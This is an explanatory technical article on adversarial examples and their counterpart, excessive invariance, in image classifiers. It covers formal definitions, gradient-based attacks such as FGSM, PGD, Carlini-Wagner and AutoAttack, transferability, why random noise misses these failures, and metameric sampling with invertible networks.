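# Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity: adversarial examples and their counterpart in neural networks

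## The two failures defined

Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity are opposite faults of neural networks, and most of what researchers know about them comes from networks that classify images. An over-sensitive network changes its answer when nothing that matters in the image has changed, while an under-sensitive network keeps its answer when something that matters has changed. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses both terms, but other papers call under-sensitivity "excessive invariance".

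Researchers expose both faults by deliberately altering an image and checking how the network classifies it. These altered images are called adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration of over-sensitivity, a photograph of a panda with a small, carefully computed pattern added. The two pictures look identical, but the network classifies the original as a panda and misclassifies the copy. Under-sensitivity is less familiar. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and some networks still classified it as a 3.

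The name "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, a barely visible change could make the network go wrong. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013, though the online edition is dated later), used a similar method to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. The counterpart took longer to get a name. It arguably appears in the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, where digits under so much random noise that they were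 hardly readable still got the correct label 51% of the time. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined the fault and built examples of it deliberately, and Tramèr and colleagues tightened the definition two years later.

### Scores, gradients and distances

A digital image is a list of numbers. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function from such a list to a label. A neural network uses many layers of arithmetic to turn the pixels into logits, one score per class, and then picks the class with the highest score as the label. A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1, but it keeps their order and so does not affect the label.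 The inputs that get the same label make up a region, and the decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest score. With only two classes, one score g(x) for each input x is enough. The malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked labelled a file "legitimate" if its score was below zero and "malicious" otherwise.

Most attacks use the gradient of a score with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. (Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which an attacker leaves unchanged.) If ∇g is the gradient at x, a small change δ moves the score by roughly ∇g · δ, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. For a linear score g(x) = w · x + b, the gradient is the weights w everywhere, and the rule is exact. A step along the gradient therefore moves the score as fast as any step of that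 length can, while a step at right angles to it initially leaves the score unchanged. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that an attacker exploits the two faults in different directions, moving along the gradient to flip the answer and across it to keep the answer the same. With 784 pixels, there is one direction along the gradient and a 783-dimensional space of directions across it.

The size of a change can be measured by its ℓ2 norm or its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Two changes can have the same ℓ2 norm but very different ℓ∞ norms. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. Turning eight pixels from black (0) to white (1) also gives an ℓ2 norm of about 2.8, but an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The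 uniform shift leaves the digit as readable as before, whereas eight white pixels in the right place may close a gap in a stroke. Researchers write ε for the largest change they allow under their chosen norm.

### The oracle

Defining either failure requires a source of correct answers for images that no dataset contains. Jacobsen and colleagues call this source the oracle, meaning a human decision-maker or, in theoretical work, the unknown true function that the classifier should match.

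In practice the oracle is a panel of people. Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label digits, half of them altered, and counted an attack as successful only if at least 70% of the answers agreed on one new label. People are a very good oracle for ordinary digits. Every labeller gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. But they reached no agreement on some of the altered images, and a random pattern of dots has no right answer. To allow for this, Tramèr and colleagues define an oracle that assigns every possible image either one of the classes or a "garbage" label, which is for images that nobody can classify.

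Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect, and the formal definitions differ largely in how much each relies on these labels.

### The formal definitions

Write f for the classifier, O for the oracle, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. Tramèr and colleagues start from an x that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = O(x). Then x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example within the bound ε if

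- f(x′) ≠ f(x), and
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

It is an invariance-based adversarial example within ε if

- f(x′) = f(x),
- O(x′) ≠ O(x), and O(x′) is not the garbage label, and
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The conditions for a sensitivity-based example do not include the oracle's label for x′, because researchers assume that no change within the bound ε alters the true label. They therefore treat any change in the classifier's answer as an error, and a computer can run the whole search without human labeling. But the assumption can be false, in which case they count a correct change of answer as a successful attack. For an invariance-based example, by contrast, someone has to confirm that the true label changed.

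The 2018 definitions by Jacobsen and colleagues put no bound on the size of the change, but they can be much stricter about what must stay the same. This can be the label, the full list of logits, or the activations (the intermediate numbers) of some hidden layer. The set of all inputs that share the chosen quantity with x is its pre-image. The three pre-images nest, since inputs with equal activations at a hidden layer also have equal logits, and inputs with equal logits have equal labels. (The paper prints the second inclusion backwards.) An invariance-based adversarial example is any other input in the pre-image that the oracle labels differently from x.

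Tramèr and colleagues observe that a definition based on labels alone is trivial without a bound on the size of the change. For any 8 that the classifier gets right, any unaltered test image of another digit that it misclassifies as an 8 would count as an "invariance-based adversarial example". The MNIST network that Jacobsen and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a test error of 0.39%, or about 39 of the 10,000 test digits. Each of the 39 would count as an example for every correctly classified digit with the label it wrongly received, so finding such examples would measure only ordinary test error. Jacobsen and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by holding all ten logits fixed, since two unrelated digits will almost never share all ten by chance. Tramèr and colleagues avoid it by limiting the size of the change.

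A network can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Engstrom and colleagues that when networks are trained to resist small perturbations, it is hard to find differently labelled images with nearly the same logits. But when Tramèr and colleagues tested such networks on bounded invariance-based examples, the networks kept the old label more often than undefended ones did. A claim that a method "reduces invariance" therefore means little unless the layer and bound are specified.

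A newer variant sets a minimum distance from the original image instead of a maximum. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for images at least δ away to which the model still gives the original label, and Borji (2026) uses the same condition in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. At large distances the results look like coloured noise. There is little direct evidence that people cannot read them, since Borji's pilot had only five participants. These noise-like images are not invariance-based adversarial examples in the 2020 sense, because the oracle gives them the garbage label and not another class. Answering confidently on an unreadable image is still a fault, but a different one from reading a clear 5 as a 3.

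### A model with two features

A single model can have both faults even when its input is two numbers instead of 784. Suppose the oracle labels a point (x₁, x₂) by the sign of x₁ alone, while the model uses the sign of 0.1·x₁ + x₂. The model then gives most of its weight to x₂, which has no effect on the true label.

| Point | Model's score | Model's label | Oracle's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 0.3 | + | + |
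| (1, −0.2) | −0.1 | − | + |
| (−1, 0.2) | 0.1 | + | − |
| (−1, 0.4) | 0.3 | + | − |
| (−1, −0.2) | −0.3 | − | − |

The model and the oracle give the same label at (1, 0.2). Lowering x₂ by 0.4 shows over-sensitivity, because the model's label flips while the oracle's, which depends only on x₁, stays the same. Lowering x₁ by 2 from the original point shows under-sensitivity, because the oracle's label flips but the model's score only drops from 0.3 to 0.1, so its label stays plus. A purer case of under-sensitivity also raises x₂ by 0.2, ending at (−1, 0.4). This move is perpendicular to the gradient (0.1, 1), so the score is 0.3 at both ends, and the pair of points meets the stricter of the 2018 conditions, which requires identical scores and not just identical labels.

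Both faults arise because the model's boundary is tilted relative to the oracle's. The oracle's boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, while the model's, 0.1·x₁ + x₂ = 0, is nearly horizontal. Moving straight down from (1, 0.2) crosses the model's boundary after 0.3 units, though it should never cross a boundary. Moving left crosses the oracle's boundary after 1 unit but doesn't reach the model's until 3. The model would make no mistakes on data in which x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, so a test set from the same source would not reveal either fault.

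In ℓ2 distance, the nearest point on the model's boundary is just under 0.3 away, and the nearest point on the oracle's boundary is exactly 1 away. With ε = 0.5, every change in the model's answer within the bound is an error, as researchers assume, and there are no invariance-based examples. With ε = 1.5, there are examples of both kinds, and the assumption is false. For instance, the model correctly changes its answer at (−0.2, −0.2), about 1.26 away, but this point still meets both formal conditions for a sensitivity-based adversarial example. For real images, no simple norm entirely avoids this problem, which Tramèr and colleagues call distance-oracle misalignment.

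### One error, two starting points

The point (−1, 0.2) belongs to the minus class, but the model labels it plus. It is an invariance-based adversarial example if we start from (1, 0.2) and lower x₁ by 2. It is also a sensitivity-based adversarial example if we start from (−1, −0.2), which the model labels correctly, and raise x₂ by 0.4, because this changes the model's answer but not the true label.

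Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, in general, if the change to an image is not bounded, the same misclassified input fits both descriptions, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose people read a digit as a 5 but a network labels it "3". The network looks over-sensitive when the digit is compared with a clean 5 that the network gets right, because it reacts to whatever distinguishes the two 5s, and under-sensitive to the difference between a 3 and a 5 when the digit is compared with a clean 3. Strictly, then, the two terms describe pairs of images, and a single misclassified image can't show which fault the network has.

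Limiting the distance from the starting point restores the distinction. The point (−1, 0.2) is 0.4 away from one starting point and 2 away from the other, so at ε = 0.5 only the sensitivity-based description applies. The comparison also determines whether a researcher searches close to a correctly labelled image for one the model gets wrong, or far from it, among images the model gives the same label, for one that shows something else.

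### Invariance that a classifier needs

Invariance is not a fault in itself. A network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection, typically takes in about 150,000 numbers and puts out one label, so it has to give the same answer to a vast number of different images. It should do so, because a cat a few pixels further to the left, or half hidden behind a chair, is still a cat. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change a nuisance if it leaves the oracle's label alone and semantic if it alters that label. A good classifier is invariant to nuisance changes and sensitive to semantic ones. Under-sensitivity is therefore always relative to an oracle and a task. The exact shade of a cat's fur is a nuisance to a network that names animals but may be semantic for one that names breeds.

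Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. The inputs are points on two spheres in a high-dimensional space, one inside the other with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point lies on. Only the distance from the centre matters, so every rotation about the centre is a nuisance. A classifier that compares this distance with the midpoint between the two radii is correctly invariant to all rotations. If it leaves the last of many coordinates out of the calculation, the computed distance of a typical point hardly changes, and they confirmed that the classifier can still reach perfect accuracy. But it is now invariant to a semantic change. By changing only the last coordinate, they could move every point on the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the output, and accuracy on the moved points fell to chance.

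## How a tiny change flips a prediction

### Many small changes add up

The two-feature model changed its answer only after one input moved by 0.3, which would be easy to see on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In an image, each pixel can change by far less, because an attacker can change all the pixels at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out the effect for a linear score, w · x + b, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

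Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. The score moves by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight. So the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one, all by the same amount. The score then rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the weights have average size m, this comes to εmn. The ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

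Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. With three colour values per pixel it contains 150,528 numbers. Let every weight have the same size m, some positive and some negative. The worst-case change moves the score by 150,528 · εm. Now suppose someone who doesn't know the weights also changes every value by ε, but tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower it. Most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is only √150,528 · εm, or about 388 · εm. The worst-case shift is therefore about 388 times the typical random one, although the two patterns have the same ℓ2 norm and the same ℓ∞ norm. (With weights of unequal size the ratio is smaller, and it falls to 1 if a single pixel carries all the weight.)

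Whether a shift flips the label depends on how far the score started from the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model, which converts a linear score into a probability, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

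### Where the linear account falls short

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same sum to work. Many networks use ReLU units, partly because they are easy to train. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into many small pieces, and within each piece every logit is exactly a linear function of the pixels.

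Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument even for linear models. More pixels increase the effect of the attack, but they can also increase the score that the attack has to overcome. The smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary is |w · x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and both the numerator and the denominator can grow with n. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and an average change of about 0.16 per pixel was enough to make either one misclassify 99% of the test digits. The experiment refutes the idea that a higher dimension always makes the problem worse, but it doesn't cover every kind of extra dimension, because enlarging an image mostly adds pixels that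 repeat their neighbours.

They also constructed a linear task without any adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is entirely black for one class and entirely white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise. Following its gradient from a black image turns the right half grey at the boundary and white well past it, where the oracle's label has changed too. A linear classifier with 10,000 input pixels therefore has adversarial examples only if its weights point in a different direction from the difference people see between the classes.

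Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account more directly on deep networks. Their paper, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gives an algorithm that finds every point along a straight line where a piecewise-linear network passes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes), following the line from an image to a successful adversarial copy. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas the linear account would place both images in the same piece if it held exactly. The gradient at the original image also approximated the gradients along the line poorly, with an average error above 250%.

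This rules out the strict version of the linear account but not a looser one. For an attack that follows the first gradient to work, the loss must rise enough over the whole step, which can happen even if the slope varies a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted the ten logits for one digit along the direction of such a step. They found long, nearly straight stretches, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

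Depth may also contribute, since each layer can enlarge a change before passing it on. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this enlargement for each layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. The limits range from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product of all eight is roughly 790,000. The true maximum for the whole network could be much lower, because successive layers may not stretch the same direction most. Szegedy and colleagues note that small limits would guarantee that no small change could do damage, but large limits alone don't prove that one can.

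The sum over pixels explains how a faint change can have a large effect and why its direction matters so much. Researchers can't use it to predict how large a change a particular deep network will withstand, so they have to attack the network to find out.

### The first searches

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give image x a chosen wrong label l, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a combined quantity instead:

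c · |r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is low when the network assigns label l with confidence, and the constant c sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. They minimised this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that uses gradients from several steps, and repeated the search with different values of c to find as small a change as possible that still made the network predict l.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measures distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. The average distortion across 64 adversarial images made for AlexNet was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet classified all the examples printed in the paper as "ostrich", although their subjects were very different.

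They did their more systematic work on MNIST. One small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified all its training digits correctly and misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Considerably stronger random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The hardest model to fool was a linear classifier whose weights they had kept very small during training. Fooling it took a distortion of 0.14, but it already misclassified 20% of the ordinary test digits.

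### One step, many steps, and the smallest change

L-BFGS was too slow for routine use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies the worst-case change for a linear score to a network that isn't linear. The attacker needs the image x, its true label y, the bound ε and access to the network's weights. The loss L is the one used in training, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of this loss with respect to every pixel. The attacker keeps only the signs and takes a single step:

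x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker takes only one step, then checks whether the label has changed. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The familiar panda picture, from the same paper, used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

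If the slope changes along the way, a single long step can overshoot or go in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It has two further inputs, a step size α and a number of steps. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the bound and repeats

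xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for projection. With an ℓ∞ bound, this means that any pixel more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. The attack usually stops after a fixed number of steps, and the attacker can start again from another random point if it fails. (The word "descent" is a little confusing, because the loss goes up. Climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

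PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the bound, since the loss could have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images until the loss levelled off. The end points were about as far apart as random points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Some of the successful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

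FGSM and PGD both fix the size of the change and raise the loss as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), went back to the question that Szegedy and colleagues had asked, which is how small a successful change can be. Their attack has the same two-part form as the earlier one, but it replaces cross-entropy with a direct comparison of logits. In the version for a target label t and the ℓ2 norm, the attacker minimises

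‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), 0 ),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The second part is positive while some other class still beats the target. It becomes zero once the target has the highest logit, and from then on the optimiser only has to shrink the change. At each value of c the optimiser takes gradient steps up to a set limit. The attacker then raises c if the attack failed and lowers it if it succeeded, and after a fixed number of rounds keeps the smallest change that worked.

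The choice of loss was important. Earlier attacks had failed against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for the distilled networks, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed them.

### AutoAttack

Many later defences also did well against the attacks their inventors tried but badly against stronger ones. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced the overstated results to three weaknesses in how researchers used PGD.

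One problem was the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its predicted labels, but the softmax then gives the top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD had little effect. When they divided the logits by a constant, which left every prediction unchanged, the same attack sharply reduced the measured robustness.

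The fixed step size was another weakness. The loss usually levels off after a few iterations at a value that depends on the step size, so a test with 1,000 iterations was not necessarily stronger than one with 50. Most papers also used only PGD or something weaker, so any defence that happened to obstruct that one method looked robust.

AutoAttack, their replacement, combines four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

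- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. This loss divides the gap between two logits by another gap between logits, so multiplying all of them by a constant has no effect.
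- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the other side of the decision boundary, also for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it, and it may query the network 5,000 times per image.

The gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

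Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. Some of these papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack scores for all 186 defended models in RobustBench, a public leaderboard. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so AutoAttack can overstate robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

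Showing that an undefended network is vulnerable doesn't require such careful testing. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a simple gradient-based attack on two widely used ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, neither of which had defensive training. The attack found small adversarial changes for 94.2% of the images with ResNet50 and 97.07% with VGG19. Both designs are about ten years old, so these figures are only indirect evidence about newer ones. Bunzel's 2026 comparison includes recent undefended models, the best of which classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but it compares them only on unaltered images. High accuracy on such images doesn't mean that a network will withstand an attack, as the MNIST network with its 1.64% test error showed.

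### Changes that work on other networks and other images

All of these attacks except Square Attack need the network's weights. An attacker who lacks them can make an adversarial image using their own network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and training a network on each half. They made adversarial digits for the first network, using the smallest distortion that fooled it. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these digits, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same changes from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, whereas random noise of that strength caused 2.7%. Changes in the same direction could therefore often fool the second network too, but they had to be larger.

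Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data all come to resemble the same linear classifier. A change that fools one should then fool the others into the same mistake. The researchers tested this by making adversarial digits with a maxout network and giving them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern and is far from linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network. This supports the explanation, though 54.3% is still high if shared mistakes come from linearity.

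A single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can also work on many images. This is true for a linear classifier because the worst-case pattern depends on the weights and not on the image. The attack on 3s and 7s that raised the error from 1.6% to 99% used one pattern, added to the digits of one class and subtracted from those of the other. For linear classifiers with quite general data, Sutton and colleagues proved that under certain conditions an attack computed for one image will, with high probability, also make the classifier go wrong on other images of the same class. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so a pattern that works on one image is not guaranteed to work on others.

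### Why random noise misses the failures

Adding random noise to test images and counting the errors is a poor way to find these weaknesses. Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary. A step of length d straight towards the boundary reaches it, but a random step of length r typically moves the image only about r/√n towards it, where n is the number of input values. For an ImageNet-sized input, √n is about 388, so random noise would typically have to be about 388 times as long as the worst-case change to have the same effect.

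Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of crossing the boundary falls exponentially as the dimension n increases. For noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r around the image, a short geometric argument shows that the chance is at most

½ · (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072. Even if r is ten times d, the chance is about one in ten million per draw.

They divided CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a separate network for each. For about 90% of the test images, a small adversarial change could flip the label. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, each up to a given multiple of the adversarial change's size, and counted the images whose label flipped at least once.

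| Largest random change, as a multiple of the adversarial one | Vulnerable CIFAR-10 test images that noise flipped |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.57% |
| 10 | 40.57% |

On ImageNet, whose images have far more dimensions, changes up to ten times as large flipped only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of these results but not their size. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random draws of noise at ten times the adversarial distance should flip at most about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but 41% flipped. The real boundaries may curve towards the image in places, or the attack may not have found the shortest path across them. Noise that strong also hides much of the image. Even so, a test with noise at twice the adversarial size would have missed more than 99% of the vulnerable images.

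Whether random noise reveals a classifier's errors depends on the margin, which is the distance between the images and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which the typical margin shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random noise does cause errors with a probability that stays above a fixed level. But a classifier with such narrow margins would be so unstable that its users would soon notice. A somewhat larger margin hides the weakness from random tests but still lets an attacker exploit it easily.

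Training on noisy images is ineffective for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel during training, the maxout network's error under FGSM was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% without noise. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the error was 90.4%. Sutton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that training with even large amounts of noise barely improved resistance to attack and substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training, which uses worst-case changes instead of random ones, is much more effective.

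### Do real attackers care about small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues objected that the small-perturbation test rarely reflects what real attackers do. A spammer can rewrite the whole message as long as it still sells the product, and nobody will compare it with an original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker needs to keep a change invisible only in the rare case where a person would otherwise notice it, and even then a limit on how much each pixel can change is a crude measure of what people notice. Talluri similarly criticizes evaluations that use a single norm, since real attackers can also move, compress or restyle an image.

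A good robustness score is limited evidence of security, because a network that withstands every change of up to ε per pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture. Talluri cites work by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack each time, the models did worse than random guessing.

A bad score is more informative than a good one, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. A network that fails within ε therefore also fails under any looser rule that gives the attacker the same knowledge of the network. The test is useful even when there is no attacker. If changing each pixel by one brightness step stops the network from recognizing a panda, the network has learned a different function from the one people use, and the two disagree on images nearly identical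 to an ordinary photograph.

The test cannot detect a network that responds too little. A classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its prediction, so it scores perfectly at any ε on the images it happens to label correctly.

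## How a large change can leave the output the same

### Why a classifier has to discard information

A classifier that gives every image the same label discards everything about its input. A useful classifier discards less, but it can't keep everything, because there are far fewer labels than possible images.

A linear classifier for MNIST digits turns 784 pixels into ten logits. A change to the image leaves all the logits the same if it meets ten linear conditions, one per logit, so there are at least 774 independent directions in which the image can change with no effect on the output. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general rule. The paper studies networks whose inputs are points joined by links, but the rule holds for any smooth function of d numbers. Near a given input, the function responds in only r independent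 directions, where r is the rank of its matrix of derivatives. A small step in any of the other d − r directions leaves the output almost unchanged. For an ImageNet network with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 logits, r is at most 1,000, so there are at least 149,528 such directions around every photograph. In a deep network these directions change as the image changes, so a method that follows them over a long distance, like that of Balasubramanian and colleagues, has to keep adjusting its direction.

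Information is lost at particular layers. A ReLU unit outputs zero for inputs of both −1 and −3, and no later layer can recover the difference. Pooling replaces a patch of neighbouring activations with a single number, such as their average. Some layers are wider than the image, such as the first layer of ResNet-50, which turns 150,528 numbers into about 800,000, but only 2,048 are left just before the logits. If two images have the same activations at one layer, every later layer also gives them the same activations, so the set of images that the network cannot separate never shrinks with depth.

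For this reason, the layer, logit and label pre-images (the sets of inputs that share the same activations, logits or label) are nested in that order, and the two-feature model shows how much they can differ in size. Its score is 0.1·x₁ + x₂, so the label pre-image of the point (1, 0.2) is the half-plane where the score is positive, and the logit pre-image is the line where the score is 0.3. If a hidden layer stored both x₁ and x₂, the pre-image at that layer would be the single point (1, 0.2).

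Counting directions shows that every classifier ignores many changes to its input, but it doesn't show whether any of those changes matter. The 774 directions around an MNIST digit might all be nuisance changes, such as a different slant or a thicker stroke. Finding out requires looking at the images in the pre-image, and most networks have no formula for producing them.

### A classifier that runs backwards

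Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem with a classifier that discards nothing before its last step. Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes a on unchanged and replaces b with b + m(a), where m is a small ordinary network. Because a is still available, subtracting m(a) always recovers b, even if m has no inverse. Ordinary networks also shrink the image by dropping or averaging values, whereas this one only rearranges them. The output therefore contains as many numbers as the input, and anyone with the weights can compute the input from the output.

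Earlier invertible classifiers ended with a linear layer that compressed the invertible network's outputs into logits and lost information. Jacobsen and colleagues removed that layer and used some of the outputs directly as logits. They call the remaining outputs nuisance variables. A network with 784 outputs and ten classes would have ten logits and 774 nuisance variables, and its label would depend only on the logits. The nuisance variables should contain everything about the image except its class, and the method tests whether they also contain information about the class.

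Jacobsen and colleagues call the method metameric sampling. It takes two images, A and B, and has three steps:

1. Run the network forwards on both images to get the logits and nuisance variables of each.
2. Join the logits of A to the nuisance variables of B.
3. Run the network backwards on the combination to get a new image.

The new image has exactly the logits of A, apart from rounding errors. Its appearance depends on which information the network stores in the logits and which it stores elsewhere. Suppose A is a 3 and B is a 5. If the logits held all the information that identifies a 3, the new image would be a 3 in the handwriting of the 5. If the new image is a clear 5 instead, the network gives that 5 the same ten logits as the original 3.

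If the network in the two-feature model outputs the score 0.1·x₁ + x₂ as its logit and x₁ as its nuisance variable, it maps the point (1, 0.2) to (0.3, 1) and the point (−1, −0.2) to (−0.3, −1). Combining the first point's logit with the second point's nuisance variable gives (0.3, −1). Running the network backwards from these values gives x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The resulting point, (−1, 0.4), has the score of the first point and the true label of the second.

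The result also depends on how the network arranges its nuisance variables. If the model had stored x₂ instead of x₁ in them, the same procedure would have produced (5, −0.2), which the oracle labels plus, the same as the original. The logit pre-image is the same line either way, but the sample lands on a different part of it. A sample that changes class therefore proves under-sensitivity, but one that keeps its class does little to rule it out.

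### Spheres, digits and photographs

Jacobsen and colleagues first tried metameric sampling on the two concentric spheres, where the true rule is known. They had earlier written a faulty classifier by hand, but this time they trained an invertible network on 500,000 points from spheres with radii of 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. It correctly classified all of these points and 100,000 more it had not seen in training.

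They then plotted the network's predictions on two-dimensional slices through the space. A slice through two randomly chosen data points showed nothing wrong, but on a slice through a data point and one of its metamers, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

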